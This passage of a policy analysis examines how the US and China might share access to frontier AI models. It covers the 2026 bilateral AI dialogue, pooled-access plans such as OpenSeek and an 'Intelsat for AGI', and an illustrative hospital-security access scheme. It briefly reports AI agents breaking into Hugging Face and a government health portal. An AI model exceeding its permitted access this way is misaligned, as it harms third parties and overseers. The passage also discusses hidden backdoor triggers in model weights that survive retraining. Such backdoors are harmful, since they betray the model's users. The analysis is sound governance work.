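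Re-running requests on a trusted copy also can't detect a behaviour hidden in the weights, because the copy has the same weights and produces the same flawed code. Choosing a neutral body to hold the copy is difficult too, because the holder reads the requests, and Crypto's customers had also trusted a neutral country.

### Running the weights oneself

A state that runs a rival's model on its own computers, with no outside connection, doesn't have to worry about the supplier reading its requests, singling out its account or swapping in a different model. It can also use the detection methods that need the model's weights. Americans who run Chinese open-weight models this way already have this protection, but China can't get it for the leading American models.

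Holding the weights doesn't remove what the developer trained into them. More training may undo open censorship, as CTGT found, but the *Sleeper Agents* experiments suggest it probably wouldn't remove a trigger nobody has found. The user state could also have its own model review the rival's code before installing it. That would catch some flaws, planted or accidental, though a weaker model will miss some of what a stronger one can hide.

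## Proposals for pooled access to AI and how each would fare

In the autumn of 2026, the United States and China agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of accidents. They have not begun to negotiate over access to each other's models, so neither has had to decide how it would inspect the other's models. Researchers have proposed much more ambitious plans, ranging from a merged US-Chinese laboratory to a ban on training models stronger than those that already exist.

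### What the two governments have agreed

President Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May to start a government dialogue on AI, and they settled some of the details in Washington in September. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting serious incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). "Super intelligence", or SI, is Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese foreign ministry called it the China-US AI Dialogue (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). The two sides also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

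Neither the American nor the Chinese government has said what counts as an incident. The analyst Paul Triolo told Voice of America that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger. OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face, and Australia said one had breached a government health data portal. Triolo added that each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to cover serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

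Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Bessent said afterwards that the two sides had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA reports that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. The Chinese account mentioned only keeping AI "under human control", as quoted in RMF24's *USA otrzymały wyraźne ostrzeżenie od Chin. Trump odpowiedział ws. Tajwanu* (2026). By contrast, when President Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear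 weapons, both governments put it in writing.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. As of early December, neither government was known to have defined what counts as an incident or offered the other access to a model.

### Keeping access out of the talks

Trump does not want to share the American lead. After Shenzhen he said that the two countries could work on safeguards together, but also that "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). He would keep restrictions on advanced chips and would not let American companies build data centres abroad. The last point is hard to take literally, since American companies already run many data centres abroad, but a strict version would rule out the guarded foreign sites that a pool might use. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade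 economist, concluded that Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. That seems right, and it makes pooled access unlikely.

Some advocates of dialogue on AI safety would keep bargaining out of the talks. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own systems safer for its own reasons and the two compare methods. Sheehan would reject a Chinese offer of safety work in exchange for looser chip controls, because a government that treats safety as a concession will do it half-heartedly. The same objection applies to offering model access in exchange for safety work, but it is weaker when the two sides trade something they can count, such as repaired software.

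Sheehan also suggests a test for what to share. Under this test, even an adversary should have a technique that makes a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable. Access to a frontier model would usually fail, because it mainly makes the user more capable.

Others doubt that much more cooperation is possible. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the limit, because China is near enough to the frontier to believe it can catch up. Chan told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

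Much of the difficulty is verification. Sheehan writes that if Chinese officials say they are testing for a danger, Americans can't simply believe them, but a long conversation will show whether the officials have thought about it. Some promises are easier to check than others. A promise not to train very large models is the easiest, because training takes thousands of specialised chips. If a supplier breaks a promise to keep a service running, the user notices at once. But a promise not to use a model for spying is almost impossible to check once the user runs the model on its own computers.

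### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Both powers are also recruiting partners, particularly in Southeast Asia (CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026)). The United States launched Pax Silica, its supply-chain alliance, in December 2025, and Japan, South Korea and Australia were among the first to sign. Members get no right to use American models, and the EU failed to get such a right when it was ready to join.

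China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and its headquarters will likely be in Shanghai. Beijing presents it as open to everyone and stresses help for developing countries. It is not known to give members a right to any particular model. Members hardly need such a right while Chinese developers publish their models' weights. If Beijing's draft export rules take effect, members may have to rely on Chinese licences, which could make membership more valuable. The United States is unlikely to join, as Trump told the Shenzhen summit that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

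### Plans built on both rivals

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes that the two governments back the merger of a leading laboratory from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, which would become "OpenSeek". It rejects disarmament because, while a government that gives up missiles can spend the money on hospitals, one that gives up frontier models also loses the medicines and economic growth they might bring. It argues that the leader would lose almost nothing by sharing.

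If two countries simply promised to share their models, either could hide its best one and hand over a worse one. Goldstein and Salib think a joint laboratory would solve this problem as long as it stayed the best in the world. Both governments would direct their AI investment to the laboratory, which would train one base model and adapt it into two versions, one for each country's politics and values. The countries would split the computing power for running models roughly equally.

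The United States would find the equal division very hard to accept. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts US capacity in October 2025 at the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips and China's at 231,000. Half of the total is 655,000, so the United States would have to give up about 39 per cent of its capacity. This figure is rough because the counts include chips used for training.

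Goldstein and Salib do not specify votes or penalties. The original problem also returns, because either government could support a better laboratory outside OpenSeek. The United States has several companies that could become that laboratory, and they raise their own money.

Under a second plan, the same two governments would jointly restrict AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers human extinction a likely result of building AI much smarter than people. The paper proposes an executive council of the United States and China, which could later admit other countries. Training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations would be illegal, and those above 10²² would need approval and monitoring. The upper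 limit is low, since training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations.

Under a plan by Scher and colleagues, governments would find existing AI chips, gather them in monitored data centres and check how they were being used. They would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence. Countries that refused would face sanctions and, if necessary, disruption of their projects. Scher and colleagues concede that the plan lacks political support and that inspections might expose secrets.

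People could keep using existing AI under the halt, but they would not gain a right to use a rival's models. A Chinese hospital that can't use Claude today still couldn't. The halt would make access more valuable, though. If nobody could train a stronger model, a licence for today's best one might stay valuable for years instead of months, and the threat to cancel it might stay effective for as long. China would be accepting a freeze while behind, so it could reasonably ask for access in return.

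### Plans that would let China buy a share

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the satellite organisation. Forethought presents the proposal as work in progress and expects many details to be wrong. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with countries important to chipmaking, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Taiwan would not be a founder, so that China could more easily join later as an ordinary member.

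The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and members would stop frontier training outside the project. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Countries in good standing would get 10 per cent, and new members could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Companies could own shares but not vote.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. If every share counts, the founders have 67 per cent of the votes, and the United States would need the support of nearly all the other founders or some of the buyers. If only shares held by voting members count, the United States would start with 52 of the 67, or 78 per cent. Only the requirement for the founders'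 consent would then restrain it, and Forethought's draft treaty omits that requirement. China could not block a major decision by itself under either count, even if it bought all 23 per cent of the shares for sale.

The technical safeguards would restrain the United States more than the votes would. Half of the data centres would be outside the country, and every founder's leaders would have access to kill switches. Forethought also proposes encrypting the weights and dividing them so that two-thirds of the founders must agree to unlock them. With nine founders, six could unlock the model and any four could prevent it, so the United States could do neither alone.

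Outsiders could buy restricted hosted access if they had not trained frontier models without permission or attacked members, including by cyberattack. Members would vote on who qualified, and outsiders who did not qualify would lose all AI-related trade. China might be disqualified from the start, because Washington already accuses it of attacking American networks.

Open global investment would rely on ordinary company ownership instead of a treaty. One or more companies would build AGI and sell shares worldwide, including to rival governments, with any one country perhaps limited to 20 per cent. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. Supporters argue that property law is better tested than any new international body, and that a rival with a share of the profits has less reason to race.

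Shares in an AI company need not bring much influence over it. In one version, some shares carry a single vote and others 1,000, and only citizens of countries that accept common AI rules can buy the 1,000-vote shares. Suppose a company has one 1,000-vote share and 99 ordinary ones. A Chinese fund with 20 ordinary shares would own a fifth of the company but have only 1.8 per cent of the votes. The shares would give it no right to use the model, and the host government could still forbid exports. The fund would then be in roughly the same position as Iran, which held a stake in Eurodif but received no enriched uranium from it.

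### Plans that leave China out

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies. Allies would share costs that could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and some would contribute chips or energy. Belfield expects the American government to make the decisions and consult the others, who could complain or leave. He thinks including an adversary would create too great a risk of espionage, but that the partnership could reassure China by sharing evidence about its own training runs.

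Belfield proposes two forms of access. Users in member countries could send requests to a central service, or the partnership could transfer the weights to licensed companies or agencies, which would adapt the model and serve their own country. He compares the second option to a central plant that ships enriched uranium to power stations, with inspectors to prevent diversion. Unlike uranium, however, weights can be copied, so a licensed agency could secretly make a copy and still show the inspector the original.

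Under central hosting, allies would have lost access on the evening of 12 June, as Anthropic's customers did. A licensed agency in Canada could have kept its copy running, although American law might have forbidden it. Belfield proposes later directing the newest chips to the partnership, perhaps exclusively, which would give Washington another means of pressure.

Abecassis and colleagues propose that "bridge powers", countries with real AI capacity but too little to compete alone, pool computing power, researchers and data to build a model without either rival. The founders would decide how to govern the project and whether to license the model, host it centrally or publish it. Whichever they chose, members would have guaranteed access, and an American order could not switch off the finished model.

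The bridge powers' plan relies on American chips, so the United States could still stop the supply. The G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 H100s in October 2025, about 7 per cent of the American total. Abecassis and colleagues expect a leading training run to cost $6.6 billion by 2028, which several governments could afford together. They also point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure overstates how many researchers the bridge powers could count on, because it includes people born in those countries who now work in California and may want to stay.

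| Plan | Members | Owner | Votes | Right to use models | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSeek | United States and China | Joint, with shares left open | Left open | One version each, with equal computing power | Left open |
| Intelsat for AGI | Allies; China may buy in | Shareholders | By shares, with 52 per cent American | Hosted, also for outsiders in good standing | Loss of AI trade |
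| Allied partnership | Allies only | Governments and companies | Washington decides | Hosted, or weights for licensed bodies | Licences and chip supply |
| Open global investment | Any investor | Shareholders | By class of share | None | Company law and the host's promises |
| Bridge powers | Neither rival | Members | Left to the founders | Guaranteed, in a form the founders choose | Left to the founders |
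| Halt | United States and China, then others | No shared model | Executive council | Continued use of existing AI | Inspection, sanctions, disruption |

### Five events

A plan may work while relations between the states are calm but fail when they worsen. The entries below are judgements about how each plan would probably fare, based on its rules and on how governments behaved in the earlier cases.

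| Plan | Military crisis | One member pulls far ahead | Leak of the weights | Misuse by a member | Sudden rise in capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSeek | Splits in two | Loses its purpose | Hurts both rivals alike | No remedy | Reaches both at once |
| Intelsat for AGI | Allies continue, China loses access | Washington could permit it | Harder, if encryption works | Remedy against all but the United States | Members can pause |
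| Allied partnership | Continues if Washington wishes | American lead is intended | Likelier with each copy | Remedy against allies only | Washington decides |
| Open global investment | Host freezes rival's shares | Investors gain money, not use | Company bears the loss | National law only | Host may take control |
| Bridge powers | Continues under American pressure | Outsiders pull ahead instead | Likelier with each site | Depends on the founders | Members may lack chips |
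| Halt | Inspections may stop | Counts as a breach | Irreversible, but hard to build on | Old models still work | Prevented at first |

The most likely military crisis is over Taiwan, which Xi raised again in Shenzhen. If China blockaded the island, both governments would call their researchers home from OpenSeek, and each would keep whatever weights and chips were on its territory. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022, and Chinese shares in an American AI company would be easier to freeze. The allied plans would be more likely to survive. But a blockade would stop most of the world's supply of advanced chips, and countries that depend on American protection would struggle to refuse Washington a larger share of the computing power they had left. The halt might survive a short crisis, since governments can monitor large data centres by satellite without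 anyone's permission.

The proposals differ in whether their rules would let one member pull ahead. Under Forethought's draft treaty, members need approval for any outside training run above 10²⁷ calculations. Approval is not listed as a major decision, so the United States could apparently use its own 52 per cent of the vote to approve a run by an American company. Punishing a breach is a major decision, which the United States could block. The proposed halt has the strictest rule, and inspectors would have a fair chance of finding the chips and electricity that a large secret training run would need.

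A leak is more likely when more places hold the weights. If each site independently had a 2 per cent chance of leaking them in any year, the chance of at least one leak across nine sites would be 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17 per cent. This is a drawback of Belfield's proposal to transfer weights, although allies could be cut off if the weights were hosted centrally. Goldstein and Salib regard leaks between the two rivals as an advantage, because both need to advance together, but a leak to a criminal group would help neither.

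None of the plans deals well with misuse by its strongest member. If a member's intelligence service used the model to break into another country's hospital networks, Belfield's partnership could end an ally's hosted access the same day, but nobody could cut off the United States. Under OpenSeek, each government would run its own version out of the other's sight. The halt would not help either, because models that can already break into networks would keep working.

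If a new model could do most AI research by itself, OpenSeek would be most useful, since both rivals would get the model at the same time and neither would have to fear the other's lead. Under Intelsat for AGI, the project would have no close competitors, so it could pause for some months to test the model. Under open global investment, the host would be most tempted to break its promise not to seize the company, because the company would be at its most valuable.

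The halt is meant to prevent such a jump, but better methods would weaken its limit. If better methods tripled what each calculation achieved every year, then after three years a legal training run of 10²⁴ calculations would match a run of 2.7 × 10²⁵ today, which is more than the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ that Belfield gives for GPT-4. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well as chips.

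China would probably lose its access in a military crisis under any plan that grants it. The first arrangement between the two countries should therefore be one whose failure both could tolerate.

### An illustration: shared use for hospital and utility defenders

Neither government has proposed the following design, and its numbers are invented for illustration. Each country would let vetted security teams from the other use one of its models, under supervision, to look for flaws in software that runs hospitals and utilities. For example, a security team at a hospital group in Chengdu might want to check the program that stores its X-ray images.

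Each government nominates 20 teams of five people. To apply, a team in Chengdu, for example, submits its registration, the names of its staff, the program it wants to test and the maker's written permission. The American government and the model's owner then have 30 days to object. At first, teams may examine only software that hospitals or utilities use in both countries. This limit answers part of the relative-gains objection, because both countries benefit when a flaw is fixed. It also makes the exchange fairer, because American teams would gain little from using Chinese models, many of which they can already download, but would benefit from every repair.

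The team installs the program on test computers with no connection to a working hospital. The model stays on its owner's servers, where it reads the code, points out possible flaws and helps the team confirm them. A filter rejects requests about anything not on the list.

If all 40 teams hold 25 sessions a day, reviewers have 1,000 to check. Checking them all at 20 minutes each would take about 42 people working eight-hour days. Reviewers could instead read every session in which the model wrote working attack code, and a tenth of the rest. They would work in pairs, with one reviewer from each country.

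The team reports a flaw to the program's maker within a day, and the maker has 90 days to fix it. The two governments learn how many flaws are awaiting repair but get no details of a flaw until its fix is released. The reviewers know the details before then, and either of them might tell an intelligence service. Using the flaw would be risky while hospitals in the service's own country ran the same program, but the government could quietly protect them first.

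If a team is suspected of misuse, for example because a member asks about a power company's firewall, the owner suspends that team at once and gives its reasons within five days. A panel of two Americans, two Chinese and a fifth person acceptable to both sides decides the case within two weeks. The other teams keep their access. Ending access for a whole country requires 30 days' notice, except in a national emergency.

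**Renewal.** The scheme lasts six months and continues only if both governments agree. They publish how many flaws were found, how many were repaired and how many hospitals have installed the repairs. At renewal, teams move to the newest model the owner offers to hospitals in its own country. Short terms limit the possible gain from one breach, which makes the repeated-game condition easier to meet.

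The scheme could fail before the first application. The American company would have to lift its ban on Chinese customers, Washington would have to approve the access, and Beijing would have to change or waive a 2021 rule that forbids giving details of an unpublished flaw to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A Chinese engineer who described such a flaw to an American model would probably break that rule.

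The next problem would be that intelligence services could exploit the security flaws found through the scheme. Chinese law requires makers to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days, and the American government has a formal procedure for deciding whether to keep a flaw secret and use it. The agreement could forbid both governments to exploit these flaws, but neither could prove that the other had broken the ban, because an intelligence service can always say that it found the flaw itself.

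American officials would also worry about distillation. If each session contains 50 exchanges, the 20 Chinese teams would produce 25,000 exchanges a day. In 32 days they would have 800,000, the size of the training set DeepSeek used for its smaller model. These exchanges would be about finding software flaws, the skill Washington most wants to protect. The owner could withhold the model's reasoning and limit each team to a few sessions a day, but this would slow the teams' work.

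If the scheme survived all this, a serious attack on an American hospital could still end it, even if none of the teams had taken part. In a crisis over Taiwan, Washington would use the emergency exception the same evening, just when Chinese hospitals most feared an attack. The Chengdu team would have to continue with an open-weight model about six months behind, but hospitals in both countries would keep the repairs they had already installed.
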